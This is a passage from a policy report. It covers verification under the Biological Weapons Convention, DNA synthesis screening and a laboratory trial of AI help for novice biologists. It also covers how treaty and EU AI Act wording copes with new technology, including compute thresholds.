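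A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V. It can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, and the accused must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation to protect itself or its allies.

Nobody used Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied it, and the UN's disarmament office said it knew of no biological weapons programme there. After consultations ended without agreement, Russia asked the UN Security Council to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia got a hearing, but the procedure could not produce a finding that both sides would accept.

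### Why there are no inspectors

The treaty has no inspectors partly because of when diplomats wrote it. Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, Western governments doubted that the weapons had much military value, and the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. A quick ban without inspections seemed better than no ban. The treaty's permanent staff, the Implementation Support Unit, began in 2006 with three people, and members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth, whereas the OPCW employs about 500.

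Biological weapons are also harder to inspect than chemical ones. A biological arsenal can weigh much less than a chemical arsenal that would harm as many people, so a state can make it in a smaller building. The OPCW can compare how much thiodiglycol a factory bought with how much it used, but this check doesn't work for bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from a small, legal sample. For the same reason, a government could destroy its stock before an inspection and replace it afterwards.

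The equipment also has peaceful uses. Weapons plants grow bacteria in tanks much like those used to make vaccines, antibiotics or beer, so an inspector who finds such a tank learns very little unless the owner cannot explain what it is for.

Inspectors can still catch a large programme if they have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council made Iraq accept UN inspectors, who could return repeatedly and demand records. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors found that it had imported far more nutrient for growing microbes than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 it admitted to a programme. It admitted filling bombs and missiles with biological agents only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under sanctions, and few governments would accept such inspections voluntarily.

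### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and is one of three governments, with the United States and Britain, that the treaty names to keep its official documents. It also committed by far the largest known violation. Soviet leaders decided to expand their existing weapons programme in the early 1970s, at about the time they signed the treaty. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. He also said it produced smallpox as a weapon, although Soviet doctors had helped lead the campaign that eradicated the disease.

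On 2 April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

The United States publicly questioned this explanation in 1980, but the treaty gave it no practical way to find out more, since the Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Western experts disagreed for years. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the American government consulted, found the story about meat plausible, and Soviet doctors presented it to American audiences in 1988.

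The truth came out through defectors and political change. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British teams visited several of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts obstructed them, but the teams left convinced that the work was meant for weapons. In 1992 Russia admitted that the programme had continued in violation of the treaty, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak.

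Meselson's own team then confirmed this on site. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release. Farm animals had died further along the same line. Two local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

The three governments agreed in September 1992 to allow visits to one another's sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The American government says Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

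The Soviet programme counts against treaties more than Syria's hidden chemical weapons do. OPCW inspectors reported for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but the BWC had no inspectors. The Soviet government broke the treaty for its first 17 years without any formal penalty. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief and exposed the Soviet programme.

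### The protocol that failed

The discoveries in Russia and Iraq persuaded many governments that the treaty needed a way to check compliance. In 1992 and 1993, experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. In 1995 the parties began to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty that would have bound the states that joined it.

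By early 2001, Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat who chaired the talks, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Each country would have declared its biological defence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its main vaccine plants and certain other sites. Staff of a new international organisation would have visited some declared sites at random and others to clear up questions. A party could also have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation, even at an undeclared site.

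The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could easily hide weapons work during such visits. He also argued that it would put the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories at risk, and that other countries could use it to weaken export controls. American drug companies had opposed random visits, fearing that inspectors would learn how they made their products.

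Mahley was probably right that visits would miss a small secret laboratory. His argument is weaker for a large programme like Biopreparat, since the 1991 visitors saw through its cover within days, even with hostile hosts. Supporters of the protocol wanted to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and had never claimed that it would catch everyone.

The worry about defence secrets was sincere, but the secrets also show why other countries wanted more openness. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included building and testing a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it came close to breaking the treaty.

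Other countries' demands were also an obstacle. Iran, China and others wanted the protocol to loosen the export controls of the Australia Group, and Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that Western countries thought would create loopholes. The talks might have failed even with American support, but most delegations that spoke that July were willing to finish the work on the basis of Tóth's text. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate altogether, and the treaty's five-yearly review conference adjourned for a year. The parties have not negotiated a binding inspection system since.

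The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention rely on a form that each government is supposed to file every year, listing its biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual disease outbreaks. They agreed on these reports, called "confidence-building measures", in 1986. About half of the parties file one in a typical year, and nobody checks the contents.

### New talks and an American proposal

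Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's mandate covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific developments and national laws, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) by Richard Guthrie, an independent observer of the meetings. The group decides by consensus, so a single member can block it, whereas the OPCW's Conference can decide by a two-thirds majority.

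The United States then appeared to change its position. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged other countries to spend less time analysing the proposal's details and more time using the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) was less hopeful, noting that Trump had spent less than two minutes on the subject and that the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades.

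AI could probably help check compliance with the BWC by searching scientific papers, trade records, satellite images and disease reports for patterns that don't fit what a government has declared. Such searches might have flagged Iraq's strange imports sooner. But software can't show what is happening inside a closed building or why somebody is growing a microbe, and those are the main difficulties. A government accused on the basis of an algorithm's results would also want those results explained, and somebody would still have to visit the site.

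The speech did not produce a quick agreement. The working group was due to finish in December 2025, but CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that the group ended its December session without adopting a final report. It met again in February and August 2026. In August the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification, so the United States had apparently not decided to accept a binding system. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft at recent sessions.

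Governments also still disagree about trade. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains that some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful uses, while others insist on their right to refuse exports. The treaty supports both sides, since Article X promises the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes and Article III forbids parties to help anybody acquire biological weapons.

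By the end of August, negotiators had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but every agreed paragraph lapses if the group cannot agree on the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal but warned that without one "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering privately whether a different forum might work better, and Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

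In early December 2026, the outcome is still open. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* lists the last session for 7 to 11 December. Even if that session succeeds completely, it would not create inspectors. The draft would recommend one new body to review scientific developments and another to organise international cooperation, and its passage on verification mostly sets out what later talks might cover. Any decisions would go to a review conference in 2027, and the group's chair wants them put into effect there at once because the following conference is not due until 2032.

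### Laws that reach laboratories

Much of the practical control over dangerous biology comes from national law. In the United States, a man with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by post in 1995, and Congress responded the next year by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. Congress extended the rules to possession after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people. A laboratory that wants to keep any of about 60 listed "select agents" must now register, let the FBI check its staff and accept government inspections. The inspectors work for the American government and look for lapses in safety and security, not for a secret state weapons programme.

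Many countries have much weaker rules, which the Security Council tried to correct with Resolution 1540 in April 2004. It requires every UN member to make it illegal for terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials for making them. Because the Council adopted it under its powers to deal with threats to peace, it binds even countries that never joined the BWC. The Council passed it only about seven months after the United States proposed it. But members choose their own laws, and the committee that oversees the resolution reviews reports and arranges help but doesn't impose penalties. More than twenty years later, many countries still have gaps in their rules on biological materials.

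Lists of pathogens have another weakness, because a laboratory can now build some viruses from their genetic code without obtaining a sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the controls on such synthesis to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Researchers often order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check each order and who placed it. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and many of the larger companies adopted screening voluntarily. A company that didn't screen could save money and time, and might attract customers the others had turned away.

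The American government has been slow to turn this custom into a rule. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health agency ASPR, describes an April 2024 White House policy that required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the policy within 90 days. The replacement came 18 months later, on 5 November 2026.

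The new policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers' identity and check orders for dangerous sequences. The policy phases in over 340 days, ending in October 2027, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But the policy does not cover privately funded buyers or machines already in use, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to run it, did not get enough money to do so.

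Other measures could close the largest gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening to all buyers. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes a bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, that would require every supplier to screen orders and customers. California's Assembly Bill 1864 proposed similar rules for that state. In June 2026, scientists, technologists and former White House officials asked for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter*. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), the European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, and Britain has said it will consider making screening compulsory.

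Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the American market. This seems plausible for large exporters, but the rules would do little about a company that sells only at home or in countries with no such rules.

At the start of December 2026, the controls have this legal status:

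| Control | Who must follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 states | Binding, without inspections |
| Yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks | The same states | A political commitment that many ignore |
| Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Binding, with no set penalty for weak laws |
| American select-agent rules | Laboratories in the United States | Law, with inspections and criminal penalties |
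| Australia Group lists | Exporters in member countries | Informal between governments, but law within each country |
| American DNA screening, federally funded buyers | Researchers and their suppliers | A condition of funding, phasing in until October 2027 |
| American DNA screening, other buyers | Nobody | Voluntary for suppliers under federal rules |

### Why attacks have been rare

Biological attacks have killed very few people since 1975. Guthrie argues in CBW Events that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and that the BWC was a major reason. The treaty helped make the weapons disreputable. No government now admits to having them or defends a right to them, and even the Soviet Union hid its programme and lied about Sverdlovsk.

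But it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from other causes. Apart from Japan's attacks on China in the 1930s and 1940s, armies had rarely used biological weapons on a large scale before the treaty. Iraq had not ratified the BWC when it filled bombs with biological agents, yet it never used them, although it used chemical weapons freely. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and built a huge arsenal anyway. In both countries, something other than the treaty seems to have prevented the use of biological weapons, perhaps fear of retaliation or doubts about the weapons themselves.

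For private groups, practical difficulty is probably the better explanation. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, had earlier spent years trying to make biological weapons. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria from a Tokyo building, but the strain was a harmless one used in animal vaccines, and no one is known to have fallen ill. The police did little to interfere, so the sect's failure was not due to the treaty or Japanese law.

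The American anthrax letters of 2001 fit the same explanation. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked with anthrax for decades at the army's biological defence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill and materials that Aum lacked. Rules that keep pathogens inside approved laboratories do little to prevent an attack by someone who works there.

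The treaty and the practical difficulty also reinforce each other. Because the BWC makes the weapons illegal, a terrorist group cannot easily hire experienced weapons scientists, buy equipment openly or get help from a friendly government. Still, if attacks are rare mainly because they are difficult, a technology that makes them easier could remove much of the protection even if the law stayed the same.

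### A laboratory trial of AI help

AI might be such a technology. In June 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American officials, said that language models, the systems behind chatbots, could give "meaningful technical guidance across the pathogen engineering process". The statement, in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, is an expert judgement about the guidance models can give. An experiment is needed to find out whether that guidance helps an untrained person in a laboratory.

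*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment so far. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, were recruited around Boston and had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone in a supervised laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, attempting five tasks that together represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

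On the main measure, four people with AI finished the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), so AI gave no detectable advantage. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone who started. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That gap was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session.

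The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it, but it probably did not increase it fivefold or more. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks before they failed.

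The models were less useful than their scores on written biology tests suggested. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and those who used AI the most did no better at growing cells. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by watching and practising. But the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' chats by RAND and the non-profit SecureBio, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Better models could give more accurate advice, even if they can't replace practice.

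The trial was too small to rule out an important effect, because so few people finished in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. The trial tested novices, so it cannot show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who would be better at spotting its mistakes.

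The models have also improved since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced AI, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The main public evidence on newer models is in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with each release. In its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology, which under the company's framework means it could meaningfully help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI applies this level as a precaution, and it doesn't show that the model has helped anyone do this. Anthropic's June 2026 warning about Mythos 5 concerned well-resourced groups, not novices.

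These reports and the trial are compatible because they concern different models and users. But outsiders can check the trial's design and figures much more easily than a developer's judgement of its own model.

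## Whether written rules must fall behind the technology

The chemical and biological weapons conventions are older than gene editing, automated laboratories and chatbots, yet nobody has had to rewrite their bans to cover them. But Britain's Online Safety Act needed changes to cover chatbots within three years. The pacing problem cannot by itself explain why some laws go out of date much faster than others. Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the difference depends largely on how lawmakers word their rules.

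### Specific, vague and general wording

Political scientists have usually assumed that precise rules work better because they leave less room for evasion. Canfil agrees for technology that the drafters knew about, but argues that for later inventions the effect depends on the kind of imprecision. He distinguishes general rules, which cover a broad category, from vague rules, which have unclear boundaries, because people often confuse the two.

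His example comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule against vehicles in a park. Suppose a town had banned "horse-drawn carriages" from its park in 1885. This specific rule would have been easy to apply and would not have covered prams, but it also would not have covered the first "horseless carriage", which appeared a year later. A general ban on "vehicles" would have covered it without amendment, since almost everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle. Under a vague ban on "fast" vehicles, the town and its motorists could have argued for years about what counts as fast.

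The distinction between vague and general rules matters more between countries than within them. International law generally lets a state do whatever no rule forbids, and often no court can settle what a rule means. Each government interprets the text itself and then has to defend its reading to the others. Opposing readings of a vague rule can be equally defensible, but a general rule makes an exemption harder to justify. A government that wants one has to explain why its new device isn't a type of the thing it promised to give up.

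Canfil therefore expected specific rules to work best on familiar technology and worst on new technology, and general rules to work fairly well on both. He also expected that lawyers working for a government that wanted a loophole would mostly advise against claiming one.

### An invented treaty about satellites

To test these ideas, Canfil ran a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. More than 1,000 people registered, and 450 practising lawyers and advanced students proved their legal training and took part. He recruited them through national security law societies at five American law schools. Each wrote a legal opinion, and the median participant spent more than two hours on it.

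The scenario takes place in 2039. An invented Orbital Convention allows each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites and any number of "permitted" ones. One country has developed a satellite called XNS and has no room left under its limit, so it can launch XNS only if the satellite counts as permitted. Canfil varied three features at random, which produced eight versions of the case:

- **The technology.** The ordinary XNS regularly returns to its starting point, though not on every pass. The novel XNS never exactly repeats its path, and it orbits the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon, which the treaty's drafters had apparently not considered.
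- **The wording.** One text used narrow terms such as "planetary barycenter" (a centre of mass around which bodies orbit). The other used looser terms such as "gravitational centerpoint", a category that includes the narrow one.
- **The client.** Some participants advised a neutral registration office that asked for an unbiased answer. The rest advised the government that had invented XNS and called it a top national priority.

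Participants classified the satellite and said how confident they were. Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point scale, on which positive numbers meant the participant thought the treaty restricted XNS.

Under the specific wording, participants readily restricted the ordinary satellite but usually allowed the novel one. Canfil reports coefficients of 1.659 for the ordinary satellite and −4.837 for the novel one, both with p-values below 0.001. These coefficients measure differences between groups, not average answers, but a difference of nearly five points is very large on a seven-point scale. Under the looser wording, participants tended to restrict both satellites, with slightly less confidence.

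Advising the government that wanted to launch XNS, rather than a neutral office, moved participants' answers by only −0.272, which was not statistically significant, but it did change the reasons they gave. Advisers to the neutral office relied on the plain meaning of the text, while the government's advisers wrote more about credibility and legitimacy and warned that other countries would see a launch as cheating.

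Canfil's experiment is good evidence that narrow wording lets new technology escape the rules, because he assigned the wording at random and the effect was so large. It is weaker evidence about how governments behave. The client was fictional, whereas real advisers can lose their jobs over unwelcome advice, and Canfil describes resignations and removals among American government lawyers since 2025. The contest also rewarded clear and persuasive reasoning, and the judges included a law professor. With 450 people, a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

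The sample was also limited to people with a connection to an American law school, although a third of them were not American and one in ten came from an autocratic country. Canfil found no difference by nationality or legal tradition. He argues that lawyers everywhere learn similar methods, which may be true, but this sample can't establish it.

Another problem with the design is that it never directly compared a general rule with a vague one. The looser treaty text contained general terms in two of its clauses and vague terms in two others, and nobody saw a version with only one kind. Canfil did this on purpose, reasoning sensibly that vagueness would divide opinion, so any agreement would have to come from the general terms.

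### Tear gas under the Geneva Protocol

Canfil's real example of a rule that lasted is the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It has fewer than 350 words and bans the use in war of "other gases" as well as poisonous ones. In March 1965, news broke that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas in combat. The chemicals included CS, which is much stronger than older tear gases, and DM, which makes soldiers too nauseated to keep their gas masks on.

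American officials expected the criticism to pass, since police forces everywhere used tear gas, but even close allies complained. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, called tear gas more humane than ordinary weapons. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, walked through a cloud of it to show that the effects wore off. But the Protocol makes no exception for gases that are not meant to kill, and officials knew that DM sometimes killed people.

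The United States had signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Richard Nixon wanted to ratify it to give his government more influence over talks on a new chemical weapons treaty. In August 1969 an official review concluded that the balance of opinion probably favoured the reading that included tear gas. The only allies that would openly support the American reading were Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, and Portugal, which was fighting a colonial war in Africa. In 1975 Gerald Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war, with some exceptions, and the United States ratified the Protocol, whose text had not changed.

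Canfil counts this as a success for general wording, but it was only a partial one. American forces used thousands of tonnes of CS before they left Vietnam, so the legal argument did little to restrain them in the war that had prompted it. Ford's Executive Order 11850 still allowed tear gas "in defensive military modes to save lives", for example in rescue missions, and presented the restriction as national policy rather than as a requirement of the Protocol. Interpretations didn't fully converge either. In February 1970 Britain, which had once read the Protocol as covering tear gas, announced that CS fell outside it.

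The Protocol's broad language put the United States on the defensive and made an exemption embarrassing to claim. But governments settled the question only in 1993, 28 years after the first reports from Vietnam, when a specific clause in the CWC banned riot control agents as a method of warfare.

### Novichok under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Canfil's example of a failure is the Chemical Weapons Convention itself. Soviet chemists secretly developed a group of nerve agents, called novichoks, that were not on the treaty's lists of chemicals. In March 2018, an attacker used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury. According to Canfil, the treaty listed banned substances so precisely that other members could not accuse Russia of a violation and had to amend the treaty instead.

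The official record contradicts much of this account. Canfil writes that Skripal, his daughter Yulia and four other people died. Both Skripals survived, according to the British public inquiry's findings in Hughes (2025), *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*. The person who died was Dawn Sturgess, a 44-year-old woman from Salisbury with no connection to the Skripals. She collapsed in nearby Amesbury on 30 June 2018 after exposure to the same nerve agent and died on 8 July. Her partner, Charlie Rowley, also fell ill but survived. Canfil also writes that everyone agreed Russia was responsible, but Russia denied it from the start.

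The bigger problem with his account of the law is that the CWC's general purpose criterion bans any poison meant for hostile use, listed or not. The schedules open with a statement that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", as OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) shows. When the lists changed, Chemistry World noted that the Salisbury attack was already a breach of the treaty. The chlorine attacks in Syria were also breaches, although chlorine isn't on the lists either.

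Britain quickly accused Russia of a violation. Nine days after the attack, the British ambassador told the OPCW's Executive Council it was "highly likely" that Russia was implicated in chemical weapons use, either by design or because it had lost control of its own materials (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*). The ambassador added that Russia had failed for years to declare development programmes dating from the 1970s. Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, according to Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*.

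Canfil suggests that a general ban on "all weaponizable nerve agents" would have denied Russia its loophole. The CWC already contains a wider ban, which covered novichok from the beginning. Novichok was missing only from the treaty's specific list. These facts support his theory about wording better than his own account does.

The same correction weakens his claim about restraint. If Britain is right, Russia used a poison that the ban plainly covered. Russia denied any involvement in the attack and did not argue that novichok was legal. A government willing to lie about the facts doesn't need a loophole, so no wording of the ban will stop it.

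### What the missing entries changed

Until the lists included novichoks, a laboratory could work with them for a permitted purpose, such as testing gas masks, without going through routine declarations and inspections.

According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments had to declare any laboratory that worked with the newly listed chemicals, then report each year on its past and planned activities. They also had to notify the OPCW of transfers between countries, and the OPCW would carry out an initial inspection of newly declared laboratories. The treaty had no explicit rules on how to declare laboratories after a change to the lists, so the OPCW's staff worked out deadlines from the existing rules and set 2 October 2020 as the final deadline for declaring existing laboratories.

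Slow drafting only partly explains the gap. Canfil notes that the United States had reportedly known about novichoks since 1990 but kept quiet during the negotiations to protect its intelligence sources. Kelle adds that when the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, nobody could verify the published chemical structures. Faster drafting would not let negotiators list a substance whose structure they don't know.

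Once governments decided to act, they needed almost 20 months. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal on 16 October 2018. The Executive Council approved it the following January, but Russia objected in April, which sent the matter to the annual conference of all members. Russia had made its own proposals, and eventually dropped the one that the OPCW's experts thought did not meet the treaty's criteria. On 27 November 2019, after what the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* calls "months of wrangling", the conference adopted both sets of changes by consensus. They took effect on 7 June 2020.

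Part of the dispute was about how general a list should be. The three Western countries proposed two broad chemical families covering at least 300 billion theoretically possible molecules. Russia objected that some of these might not be very toxic and wanted narrower versions that would have covered only seven. Members adopted the broad families but also added an entry from Russia's proposals that named a single chemical.

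About ten weeks after the new lists took effect, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok nerve agent. The OPCW found that it combined features of a broad family and of the single-chemical entry but matched neither. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The general ban still covered the new agent, as it had covered the one in Salisbury.

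### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU AI Act had the same kind of gap as the CWC's lists, but no general ban to cover it. The draft defined AI by a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods. Its main duties applied to a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether people could repay a loan. Whether a system was high-risk depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind.

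That approach suited a program that only sorts job applications, but not a model that can also write software and answer medical questions, because the provider of such a model has no single purpose in mind. The problem became obvious when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the draft.

The CWC also relies on purpose, but the purpose is that of whoever holds the chemical, and a chemical can count as a weapon even if it is unlisted. Under the draft AI Act, a use missing from the list carried few duties, whatever harm it might do.

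Lawmakers noticed the gap before they passed the law. The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, drops the list of techniques in favour of a broad definition of AI. It also adds rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as those that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. In Canfil's terms, this definition is both general and vague. It will probably fit models that nobody has designed yet, but a developer may not know whether its own model is general enough to count. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

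The most capable general-purpose models have extra duties. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act applies these duties to models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 combines a broad standard with a number to decide which models those are:

- The broad standard is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
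- The law presumes that a model meets the standard if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception.
- The Commission can also designate a model below that number, after considering evidence such as benchmark results and how many people use the model.

The number is much easier to change than the CWC's schedules. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, then has three months to block the change and can extend that period by another three. Under Article 51, better algorithms and more efficient hardware are reasons for an adjustment. The process could take less than a year, compared with almost 20 months for novichok.

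The broad standard would keep up with the frontier because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, but this also creates a weakness. As the best models improve, the standard may no longer cover an older model that is just as dangerous as before.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a provider, order it to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these powers more than five years after the draft and nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. Four months of enforcement is too short a time to judge whether the rules work.

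The duties for high-risk uses have taken even longer. They were due to begin in August 2026, with a further year for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay came from unfinished technical standards, not from technology outrunning the text. The Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and robustness, and companies were still waiting for the standards bodies to explain what that meant.

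The European Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, and it became law about eight months later, on 27 July 2026. This shows that a legislature can amend an AI law within a year when enough of its members want to, though this amendment mainly gave companies more time to comply.

### How long a compute threshold lasts

Regulators set thresholds in training compute because they can measure it before anyone runs the model and because it roughly indicates what the model can do. But as training becomes more efficient, equally capable models need less compute and can fall below a fixed threshold.

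Suppose the first model that can give serious help with a cyberattack takes 10²⁶ operations to train. That is ten times the EU's threshold, so the law covers it comfortably. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold each year, another developer could match the model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. After 25 months the developer could stay below the threshold. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold margin lasts 12 × log 10 ÷ log *r* months:

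| Yearly fall in the compute needed | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The slowest rate in the table is close to the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. The 95% range is five to 14 months, so a tenfold margin could last from 17 months to almost four years.

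The fastest rate comes from a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argued that the yearly fall might be as much as 60 times for developers who are catching up with an ability already demonstrated by others. Followers can learn from the leader's methods and train on the output of its models, so they plausibly progress faster than the whole field. But Scher's estimate comes from a quick analysis of a few recent models, so it deserves less weight than a systematic study. The rates of 6 and 16 show what happens between these two estimates.

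Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether a model can help with a cyberattack. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the apparent progress comes from methods that save a lot of compute in very large models but little in small ones. If this is right, there is no single rate of progress, and small developers may catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

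At a rate of threefold a year, the Commission could review its threshold every 18 months and lower it in time, but at sixtyfold, a delegated act might arrive after the margin had gone. The Commission's power to designate smaller models would then matter more than the threshold, though it would only help if somebody noticed what a smaller model can do.

A threshold can also go out of date by covering too many models. GPT-4, the first model above 10²⁵ operations, appeared in March 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Regulators have to keep raising the threshold if they want to cover only the frontier, but keep lowering it if they want to cover a particular dangerous ability. A single threshold can't do both for long, so lawmakers have to decide which they want to cover.

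### What wide wording costs

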